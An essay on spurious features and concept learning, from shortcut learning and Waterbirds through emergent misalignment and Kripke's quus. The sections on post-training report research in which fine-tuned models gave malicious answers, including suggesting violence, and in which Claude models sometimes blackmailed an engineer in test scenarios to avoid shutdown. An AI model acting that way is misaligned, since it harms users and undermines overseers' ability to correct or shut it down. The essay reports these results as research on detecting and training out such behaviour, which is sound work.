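Suppose a training set contains 100 photographs of cows, 95 on grass and 5 on sand, and 100 photographs of camels, 95 on sand and 5 on grass. A network could learn to call an animal a cow if it stands on grass. It could also learn to recognise a cow's shape, which is harder because animals turn, lie down and hide behind one another. Suppose that judging by shape gives the right answer 90% of the time on any background.

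| photographs | grass rule | cow rule |
|---|---|---|
| training set | 95% | 90% |
| new photographs with the same mix | 95% | 90% |
| half of each animal on each background | 50% | 90% |
| 20% of cows and 80% of camels on grass | 20% | 90% |

Training that minimises average error will select the grass rule. Testing on held-back photographs will not reveal the mistake, because they have the same mix of backgrounds as the training set. Using both features does not help either. In the training set, grass favours "cow" by 19 to 1, while a cow-like shape favours it by only 9 to 1. When the two disagree, the background is more likely to be right, so a learner that weighs them perfectly gives the same answers as the grass rule.

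Find-S would delete "grass" after one photograph of a cow on sand, but it would also delete "four legs" after one photograph in which a fence hides a leg. A learner that tolerates exceptions can keep "four legs", but for the same reason it can also keep "grass". If all 100 cows stood on grass, even Find-S would keep "grass", and the photographs could not show whether grass belongs to the concept, just as observed emeralds cannot rule out "grue".

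### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule like the grass rule a shortcut. It works on new examples from the same source as the training set but fails on examples that differ systematically from them. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned the locations.

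Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures favours shape over position or pixel count, although most people expect a learner to use shape. A convolutional network could not have relied on position, because convolution treats every position alike. Designers can therefore exclude a spurious feature by choosing a suitable inductive bias, provided they think of the feature beforehand.

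Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so recognising the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia fairly well. Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint.

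Some shortcuts give too much weight to a feature that does belong to the concept. Networks often classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is a reasonable clue to what an animal is, so the error is in giving shape almost no weight, much as in feature suppression.

### The Waterbirds test

The best-known test for spurious features, Waterbirds, comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). It has nearly the same structure as the cow example. According to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), the training set consists of 4,795 pictures that combine birds from one collection with backgrounds from another. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 training pictures show the rarest combination, waterbirds on land.

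Average accuracy can hide this failure almost completely, so researchers report accuracy for each of the four combinations of bird and background and focus on the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), ordinary training averaged 98.1% when the combinations were as common as in the training set, but reached only 70.7% on the worst group.

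One remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), reduces the error in whichever group has the highest error instead of the average error. By that standard the cow rule does better than the grass rule even on the original training set, because the grass rule gets every cow on sand wrong. In the 2022 paper, ordinary training scored 60% on the minority groups and group DRO scored 83%. But to use group DRO, someone must first suspect the background and then record it for every training picture. With backgrounds recorded for only some pictures, the paper's own method scored about 65%.

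### Features that people cannot see

People can see grass and would reject it as part of the concept *cow*. Networks also use features that people cannot see, and some of these are not mistakes. Researchers had long puzzled over the carefully chosen noise that fools networks but not people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed it to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well but that tiny changes to the picture can reverse. Their main experiment can be set out as follows:

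1. Take a photograph of a dog and alter it slightly until a trained network calls it a cat.
2. Label the altered picture "cat", although people still see a dog.
3. Do the same with the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
4. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, yet the new network trained on it classified ordinary photographs well. It could not have learned to do this from the visible animals, so it must have learned from the alterations, and the same patterns must occur in photographs of real cats.

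*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the experiment. In one, the new labels were random, so the visible features predicted nothing. In the other, networks could also learn from the visible features, but these pointed to the wrong class. For example, if every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns the shape of dogs will call real dogs cats. Even in this version, networks learned the non-robust features. The paper adds that some misleading noise exploits a blind spot in one particular network rather than features of the data, so the explanation does not cover every case.

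Ilyas and colleagues also removed the non-robust features from a training set. Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that networks trained on what remained were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Buckner also cites an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels networks would give to misleading pictures, so some of these features are not entirely invisible to people.

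A misleading feature, such as grass in pictures of cows, stops predicting the label on new data, such as pictures of cows on a beach. A non-robust feature may be alien to people, but it still predicts the label in new photographs that nobody has tampered with. A feature can also be useful when people can't see it. Nobody can see that gold atoms have 79 protons, yet this is the best feature for identifying gold. However, nobody can change the number of protons and still have gold, while changing a few pixels can remove the alien pattern and leave the cat as it was. The pattern is evidence of a cat, not part of what makes something a cat. Whiskers are also only evidence, so that is no reason to avoid such features when sorting holiday photographs. But because the pattern is so easy to remove, there is reason to avoid relying on it where someone might tamper with the pictures.

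### Keeping only the links that hold everywhere

In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a general remedy for spurious features, invariant risk minimisation. It needs training examples from several environments, such as different regions, hospitals or years, and tries to keep only features whose link to the label is the same in all of them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the objective, which is to choose *φ* and *w* to minimise

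Σ<sub>*e*</sub> *L<sub>e</sub>*(*w* ∘ *φ*), where *w* minimises *L<sub>e</sub>*(*w̄* ∘ *φ*) over all classifiers *w̄*, for every environment *e*.

Here *φ* turns a picture into a representation, *w* turns the representation into a prediction, and *L<sub>e</sub>* is the average loss in environment *e*. The condition requires a single classifier to be the best possible in each environment separately.

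Suppose the photographs of cows and camels come equally from two regions. The background fits the animal 99% of the time in the first region and 91% in the second, for an average of 95%. If *φ* records only the background, the best prediction for an animal on grass is a 99% chance of a cow in the first region and a 91% chance in the second. No single classifier can make both predictions, so the condition excludes this *φ*. If *φ* records only the shape, the best prediction is 90% in both regions, so *φ* meets the condition.

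Checking every possible classifier is impractical for a large network. The usual version therefore replaces the condition with a penalty, which *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) gives in this form:

Σ<sub>*e*</sub> [ *L<sub>e</sub>*(*h*) + *α* (gradient of *L<sub>e</sub>*(*t* · *h*) with respect to *t*, at *t* = 1)² ]

The predictor *h* combines *φ* and *w*, *t* multiplies its output, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient measures how quickly the loss would change if the predictor became slightly more confident. If the gradient is not zero, a different level of confidence would suit that environment better.

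The grass rule outputs the logarithm of the odds, which is ln 19 = 2.94 for a cow and −2.94 for a camel. More confidence would reduce the loss in the first region and less would reduce it in the second, so the gradients are −0.12 and 0.12. With *α* = 100, the loss of 0.40 and the penalty of 2.77 add up to 3.17. The cow rule has a higher loss, 0.65, but no penalty. The method therefore selects the cow rule, although ordinary training on the same photographs selects the grass rule.

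A predictor can avoid the penalty by always outputting zero, because multiplying zero by anything leaves it unchanged. Such a predictor gives every animal a 50% chance of being a cow, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.69, in each environment. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports losses on handwritten digits whose colour goes with the label in training but is misleading in the test. Ordinary training had a loss of 0.36 in training and 1.44 in the test. The penalty method had 0.69 in both, the same loss as constant guessing, while an ideal reference predictor had 0.57 and 0.58. A different way of enforcing the condition reduced the training loss to 0.62 but left the test loss at 0.69.

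Another problem is that a small penalty does not guarantee good behaviour on new data. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that matches the ideal one on nearly all the training examples and the ordinary one everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny, but it fails as ordinary training does on test data far enough from the training data. The method also needs environments in which the spurious link varies. If the background fitted the animal 95% of the time in both regions, the method would accept the grass rule.

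Such methods have improved since then, but they still depend on knowing what will change. Waterbirds remained a standard test in late 2025, when *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used it to compare group DRO with newer methods. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the minority group, for example by changing which species of bird it contained. One leading method had coped with unusual backgrounds, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the birds on them were unusual too.

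Larger models have not removed the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) uses a test in which the scenery and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, are both spuriously correlated with the type of car. *SPELUNKA* (2026) points out that nobody has a list of the spurious links in such models, so researchers have to search for them. Researchers can also blame the wrong feature. An earlier test had attributed errors by CLIP, a system trained on pictures and captions, mainly to backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that these errors came from unusual viewpoints, changes of scale and confusion between similar kinds.

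### Insecure code and old bird names

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by post-training it on many collections of examples, each meant to teach some behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that models also learn whatever else the examples in a collection share. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Something about the question had evidently triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Murray and colleagues traced many such failures in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public, to simple patterns in that data. People agree on which animals are cows, but the examples showed only that the model should sometimes contradict a user, and rarely showed when it should not.

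In other cases, a narrow set of examples changes a model's behaviour almost everywhere. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer containing a security flaw, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) recount in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

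Later experiments produced broad changes that were not malicious. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The examples contained only bird names, but the model had apparently learned to answer like someone from that era.

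### Which feature did the answers share?

The answers in Betley's training set were all computer code, insecure, and harmful to someone who had not asked for insecure code. Any of these shared features might have caused the broad effect. Researchers separated them by changing one at a time, as Winston's teacher did with near misses of an arch. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the two controls that used code, and Wang and colleagues tested advice instead of code.

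| training answers | code? | harmful? | did the user ask for it? | broad effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insecure code | yes | yes | no | yes |
| secure code | yes | no | yes | no |
| insecure code, for teaching | yes | yes | yes | no |
| wrong advice on car maintenance | no | yes | no | yes |
| good advice on car maintenance | no | no | yes | no |

The two collections with a broad effect have only unrequested harm in common, and no other collection contains it. These controls are strong evidence that the model learned more than a way of writing code. They do not establish how the model represents what it learned, or how far what it learned extends.

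Marks and colleagues think a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on, and that further training makes some of them more likely. Someone who slips security flaws into code is probably malicious or careless, and someone who uses old bird names probably lived long ago. This explains why asking for the insecure code removes the effect, since writing it on request isn't a sign of malice or carelessness.

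Researchers have also looked for such a character inside the models. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after training on bad answers. Strengthening one of them, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening the most effective one produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. Strengthening randomly chosen features, as a control in three of the models, produced averages of 0.2% or less. These experiments show that the features affect behaviour, but not that training works only through them.

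Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the model takes on a single evil character. They used the model's vectors from before training to measure how far each test question was from the average of the training questions. After training, the model tended to give more evil answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. They averaged the answers to groups of up to 20 questions and picked the best layer, which both tend to strengthen a correlation, but the pattern appeared in all 12 combinations of model and training set. When they told a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that they could use vectors from before training to predict which questions would get bad answers.

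The format of the training examples matters as well. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice, the effect fell by about half. They also identified a direction associated with misbehaviour in models trained on insecure code, and found that removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model misbehave more. Vetter and colleagues found that web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause the effect, but questions and answers that a model had written from the same pages did. The models therefore seem to have learned something less general than evil and more general than insecure code, and partly tied to the training format. A character could still be part of the explanation if it becomes more active on questions like those in training.

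*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the narrow effect of training, on the subject trained, and the broad effect, on other subjects, usually grow together. After training on unsafe medical advice, a model's rate of unsafe medical answers closely predicted its rate of unsafe answers about home repairs, and the relationship was nearly the same for five models. Training for less time or limiting how much the weights could change mostly reduced both rates together. Changing only the last three layers let a model learn the unsafe medical answers with less effect on other subjects. How general a feature a model learns therefore depends partly on which layers are trained.

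Some of the evidence may itself reflect a spurious feature. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the effect of the insecure code. In separate experiments, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found a quick recovery at first, but traced most of it to a difference in answer length. Domingues and colleagues add that models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour can misbehave in quite different ways, and they consider the cause unsettled.

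Reading the examples is a poor way to find out what a model will learn from them. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) had 21 machine learning researchers read ordinary-looking training sets and choose which of eight behaviours each set would cause. The researchers chose a behaviour that the set did cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A recent language model was right in 86%, partly because it often gave an answer that was correct for two thirds of the sets. Some of the effects did not recur when Ye and colleagues repeated the training.

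### Advice that carried over

Good behaviour can generalise badly, just as a concept of cows can. In 2025 Anthropic tested its Claude models in fictional situations where an AI agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and the models sometimes did. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model.

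| further training | amount of text | misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 22% |
| cases like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| the same kind of cases, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| more cases with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on cases like the tests improved a model's results on the tests but not on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best overall on the audits. In the cases like the tests, the AI always had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, so a model could learn to behave well only in that kind of story. In the advice, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. The two sets of examples shared little except the ethical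 reasoning, which the audits also required.

The subject of the advice was not enough by itself. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehaviour rose to 19%, so the advice may have worked partly because its answers were better. The tests and audits cover a limited range of situations, and the researchers do not claim that the method would stop every kind of misbehaviour.

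A further experiment varied a feature unrelated to ethics. Nearly all the earlier harmlessness training used conversations in which the model had no tools, such as a program for sending email, so the examples of good behaviour shared the absence of tools. Kutasov and colleagues changed this by adding descriptions of tools that the model did not need, along with more varied instructions, and left the users' requests unchanged. Behaviour on the tests improved slightly but significantly faster during training.

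Learning from shared features works when the feature the learner picks up stays linked to the concept in new cases. Varying everything else in the examples makes this more likely, but people can vary only what they think of, and the learner's inductive bias still affects which feature it picks up. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they should have, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples but different documents adopted different values.

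## Relations and rules that a list of features does not capture

A learner that identifies cows by the grass in a photograph has picked the wrong feature, but the right one, the cow's shape, is in the same photograph. Some concepts do not apply to single things at all. The number two applies to a pair of cats but to neither cat alone, and matching is a relation between one sock and another.

### Frege on the two cats

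In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the German logician Gottlob Frege attacked the view that people arrive at numbers by ignoring the differences between the things they count. He argued that someone who ignores whatever distinguishes a white cat from a black cat gets the concept *cat*, not the number two. The cats themselves are still white and black, and *cat* is a single concept however many cats there are.

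Frege then posed a dilemma. If the things counted keep their differences, putting them together gives a heap of particular things, which is not a number. If someone could remove every difference, nothing would distinguish the things from one another, and only one would remain.

Husserl, who later attacked the empiricists' account of likeness, had earlier tried to derive the concept of number by abstraction. On his early view, a person who ignores what the members of a group are like is left with "something and something and something", which he took to be one plus one plus one. *The Fourth Way* rejects every step of this and refers to Frege, who had already noted that "and" does not mean "plus", since gold and gold and gold is just gold.

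Frege held that a statement of number is about a concept. The same things on the floor are one pair or two shoes, depending on which concept someone uses to count them. This also explains zero. If Venus has no moons, there are no things whose differences anyone could ignore, but the concept *moon of Venus* still has a number, which is zero. Two concepts have the same number if the things that fall under one pair off exactly with the things that fall under the other, as knives and plates do when a waiter lays one knife beside each plate.

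Frege's argument does not refute the common-feature account of ordinary kinds, because he grants that ignoring the differences between cats yields the concept *cat*. A defender of the account could try to explain number by comparing groups instead of their members. Two cats and two shoes have in common that the cats can be paired one to one with the shoes, but this is a relation between the groups, and no single cat or shoe has it as a feature.

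Frege also had a more general complaint about concepts defined by a list of features. He compared such a concept to the area where several regions of a map overlap, whose boundary consists of lines already on the map. More fruitful definitions, such as that of a continuous function, draw new lines, which Find-S cannot do because it can only mark out overlaps.

### Same, between and arch

The simplest concept that needs a new entry in the list of features is *same*. Suppose each example is a pair of shapes, with 0 for a circle and 1 for a square.

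| left | right | same? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | no |

The two "same" pairs have no feature value in common, so Find-S cannot learn the concept. A single unit with weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and a constant *c* also fails. It responds to both "same" pairs only if *c* > 0 and *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + *c* > 0, which add up to *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*c* > 0. But to not respond to the other two pairs, it needs *w*<sub>2</sub> + *c* ≤ 0 and *w*<sub>1</sub> + *c* ≤ 0, which add up to *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*c* ≤ 0, a contradiction.

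Two units in an earlier layer solve the problem. One computes left minus right, the other computes right minus left, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. Both outputs are zero exactly when the two inputs are equal. This works for any pair of numbers, including pairs absent from training. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a small network from such units. It takes two pairs of numbers and determines whether the numbers are equal in both pairs or in neither.

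*Between* is a relation among three things. If *p*, *q* and *r* are positions along a road, *q* is between the other two when (*q* − *p*)(*r* − *q*) is positive, and moving *p* can make this false without changing *q*. Likewise, a list of parts does not distinguish an arch from a heap of the same three blocks, which is why Winston's near misses changed only the support and contact between blocks. Plotkin's algorithm can generalise over such relations, but only if someone has already written them into the examples.

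### Can networks learn "same"?

A network with enough units can represent the relation *same*, but it may not learn it in training. Researchers often tested this with the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test of 2011, a set of 23 tasks that depend on how shapes in a picture are related. According to *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025), convolutional networks that were very good at naming objects largely failed these tasks in early experiments.

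Later networks did learn to sort pictures of two abstract shapes into "same" and "different", but their ability was narrow. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers, who trained networks on one family of outlines. The networks usually classified similar-looking outlines correctly, but misclassified pictures that showed sameness or difference with lines or arrows.

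*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports that networks trained from scratch to judge whether objects were the same or different tended to memorise their examples. Networks first trained on large collections of ordinary images, and then on the task, could also judge new objects of the same kind. Under certain conditions, transformers that started from CLIP's training on pictures and captions were almost 100% accurate on quite different kinds of picture.

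In the 2025 paper, convolutional networks learned the relation through meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. Convolution was therefore not the main obstacle. When the tasks vary, shortcuts that work for only one kind of outline become less useful, and sameness is what the tasks still have in common. In a way, this applies the common-feature method to tasks instead of objects.

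### Bongard problems and ARC

In 1967 the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published a set of puzzles that test concepts of this sort. Each has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver must find what the left six share that the right six lack. For example, all twelve pictures might show an outline and a dot, with the dot inside the outline in the left six and outside it in the right six.

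Twelve pictures are too few to rule out every accidental solution. If an irrelevant feature has a one-half chance of appearing in each picture, it will separate the left six from the right six by chance once in 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, times. A solver that considered 10,000 such features would find two or three that fit. People rarely notice these accidental solutions because they consider so few features.

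*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models that take both pictures and text did poorly on Bongard problems. The models seemed to struggle mostly with reading the pictures and less with reasoning. They are now old, and their scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

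In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, the solver must both find a rule and apply it. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that show the same kind of change, such as the removal of the top and bottom objects. The solver must then make that change to a new grid and get the result exactly right. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only basic notions that people have from early on, such as object, number and simple geometry.

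People averaged 64% on one public set of the original puzzles. The best program in the 2024 competition scored about 54% on a somewhat harder private set, and soon after, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on another. Chollet and colleagues then made a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games with no stated rules or goal. The table gives recent scores.

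| test | system | score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | competition winner, 2025 | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | competition winner, 2026 | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | competition winner, 2026 | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's set-up | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's set-up | 99.9% |

The competition results come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special set-up. The figure of 62.7% is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the figure of 99.9% is from Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). A harness is the software that runs a model during a test and determines, among other things, what it can remember from earlier moves. ARC Prize's harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings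 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better when it could keep its previous reasoning and condense a long history. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A low score on these games can therefore be due more to poor memory than to an inability to work out rules.

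One successful method makes the rule explicit. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several copies of a language model each write and test programs that turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids. A program can express "remove the top object" for objects of any shape and colour, which a list of features for each grid cannot. For the games, the system tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out, much like a learner with a version space.

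### Correct grids and intended rules

A program can reproduce every demonstration and still follow a rule that the puzzle's designer did not have in mind. To study this, Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, or same and different. According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), ConceptARC's designers found many of the original ARC puzzles too hard even for people, so they made the new ones easy. They also varied each concept systematically.

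Beger and colleagues asked three models from 2025 for both the answer to each puzzle and the rule behind it. They presented the puzzles as pictures or as text in which each colour is a number, which is the usual format in ARC tests. The table shows results for models that could also write and run short programs.

| | text: correct grid | text: share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | pictures: correct grid | pictures: intended rule |
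|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who worked from pictures, got 73% of the grids right, and about 7% of their correct grids were accompanied by an unintended or wrong rule. In one puzzle the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to list the rarest colour numbers and take the second smallest. This rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the correct answer, although the numbers were arbitrary codes for the colours.

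The comparison is a little unfair to the models. People saw colours without numbers, so they could not have used the order of the codes, and nobody has tested people on the text version. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was also missing or too unclear to classify. With pictures, all three models found the intended rule more often than they managed to apply it, so counting correct grids understated their grasp of the concepts, although it overstated their grasp in text.

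More than one rule can fit every demonstration, just as both "green" and "grue" fit the emeralds examined so far, so a system that picks an unintended rule has not made a mistake in logic. The rule that counts as right is the one the designer intended. The 2026 scores do not measure how often newer systems find the intended rules, because the competitions check only the grids. Researchers could find out for systems like Frieder's by reading the programs.

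### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argued that the same difficulty affects even addition. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, which Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, define as follows:

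*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. Every sum she has done fits both rules, so a learner that extracted what those sums have in common would have no basis for choosing between plus and quus. She could reply that she was following the method she learned at school, adding column by column and carrying. But she has also applied that method only a finite number of times, and the sceptic can ask what she meant by "carry".

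Unlike "grue", which concerns what to predict, Kripke's "quus" concerns what someone meant all along, so the puzzle is harder to solve by appealing to what they would do. Even if they were always disposed to answer 125, that does not make the answer correct, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, especially with long sums. Kant's view that a concept is a rule does not help, because it does not explain what makes a person's rule this one and not a similar one.

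In Kripke's own solution, an answer counts as correct if it survives the practice of a community whose members check and correct one another. Barman and colleagues object that this determines which answers are correct without explaining what ability produces them. They add that testing a model against a fixed set of questions and answers is not a practice of that kind.

Networks allow another possible answer, because researchers can look inside them. Geiger and colleagues argue that a system follows a rule if its parts affect one another as the steps of the rule require. Suppose their network receives 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the network outputs "disagree". If someone replaces the internal numbers for the second pair with the numbers the network would produce for 0, 0, the output should change to "agree", and it does. A table that stored the sixteen correct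 answers would have no such parts to replace. A network that computed quus would need an internal part that depended on whether a number had reached 57.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks only past outputs could decide between the rules. But it depends on which ways of matching parts to steps we accept, and Geiger and colleagues warn that under lax standards we would credit a system with too many representations. Also, a real network can only handle numbers up to some size, so the sceptic can put the exception beyond that limit, where no part of the network could reveal it.

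### Addition with more digits

Barman and colleagues study the puzzle by training language models to add numbers with up to a certain number of digits, then testing them on longer ones. The rule for addition stays the same, so a model that has learned it should add the longer numbers correctly, apart from occasional errors.

A Llama model with one billion parameters, trained to add numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94.4% of new sums in that range right but only 0.1% of sums with 16- or 17-digit numbers. Errors accumulating over the extra digits cannot explain the drop, because accuracy would have stayed close to 90% if the risk of error per digit had stayed the same.

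Some additional structure helped. The next table shows results for a small Qwen model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits.

| method | up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| extra information about each number's value | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| extra information about each digit's column | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The column information specifies which digits line up but not how to carry, yet it made the largest difference on the longest sums. Anyone who thinks inductive bias solves the problem of induction in practice can cite this result, since the right bias moved the model from a rule that stops at 20 digits towards one that continues. Barman and colleagues accept that the bias accounts for most of the improvement, and take this to confirm that the examples alone did not determine the rule. The two sides seem to agree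 about what happened. The part of Kripke's argument that remains is that we call the bias good because we already want the model to learn plus.

Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer sums also test two abilities together, representing a longer number and adding it correctly. A model that has never received a sixteenth digit may fail to represent the number, whether or not it can add. But in the Llama model, special training raised how often the last digit of the sum could be read from the internal vectors from 12.7% to 84.8%, and accuracy on longer sums still collapsed.

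### From a word problem to a function

Another experiment resembles Plotkin's replacement of constants with variables. The model receives a problem in which Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Given the labels *a* = 16, *b* = 3, *c* = 4 and *d* = 2, it should produce the function (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. It must then use the function it produced to solve a problem about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The correct answer is 205 × 17, or $3,485.

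Barman and colleagues used 214 such pairs. Two Qwen models scored similarly when they solved the second problem directly, at 91.6% for the larger and 90.2% for the smaller. When they had to go through the function, the larger scored 86.9% and the smaller only 72.0%, a difference that was not visible in ordinary test scores.

With much larger quantities in the second problem, the larger model's score fell to 43.5%. The model had found the correct function for 191 of the first problems. Using those functions, it answered 181 of the second problems correctly with ordinary numbers and 90 with the larger ones. The functions were just as general in both cases, so the additional errors were in basic arithmetic and are little evidence about the model's ability to abstract. The task is also easier than forming a concept in one respect, because the researchers had already decided which quantities should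 become variables.

In a third, more damaging test, Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit rule for adding one digit at a time and asked for every intermediate step. With five-digit numbers, the larger Qwen model gave the correct sum in 90 of 100 cases, but followed the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. As with ConceptARC, a correct answer was weak evidence that the model had used the intended rule.

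Barman and colleagues' conclusion that models have not mastered abstraction or the repeated application of a rule is too broad. They tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters, mostly without tools, and they note that tools might extend the results. A current model can write a short program for addition and run it on numbers of any length that fits in memory. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that in every network of points and lines that removing a single line cannot disconnect, some collection of closed loops covers each line exactly twice. There are infinitely many such networks, so a pattern found in finitely many cases could not prove it. However related models perform on 24-digit sums, a system that proves such a statement can reason with general rules.

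None of this could answer Kripke's sceptic, who can also ask what a human mathematician means by "every", since the mathematician has used the word only finitely many times. But the strong models' results do show that failures on long sums are a poor basis for judging language models in general.

### The Apperception Engine

The column information in Barman's experiment was a bias specific to arithmetic. Richard Evans and colleagues built a program with a much more general bias, taken from Kant. Their *Making Sense of Sensory Input* (2021) describes the Apperception Engine, named after Kant's term for the unity of a mind's experiences. The program receives a short series of sensor readings and searches for a theory that explains them. A theory consists of objects, their initial state, and rules for what goes together and what follows what.

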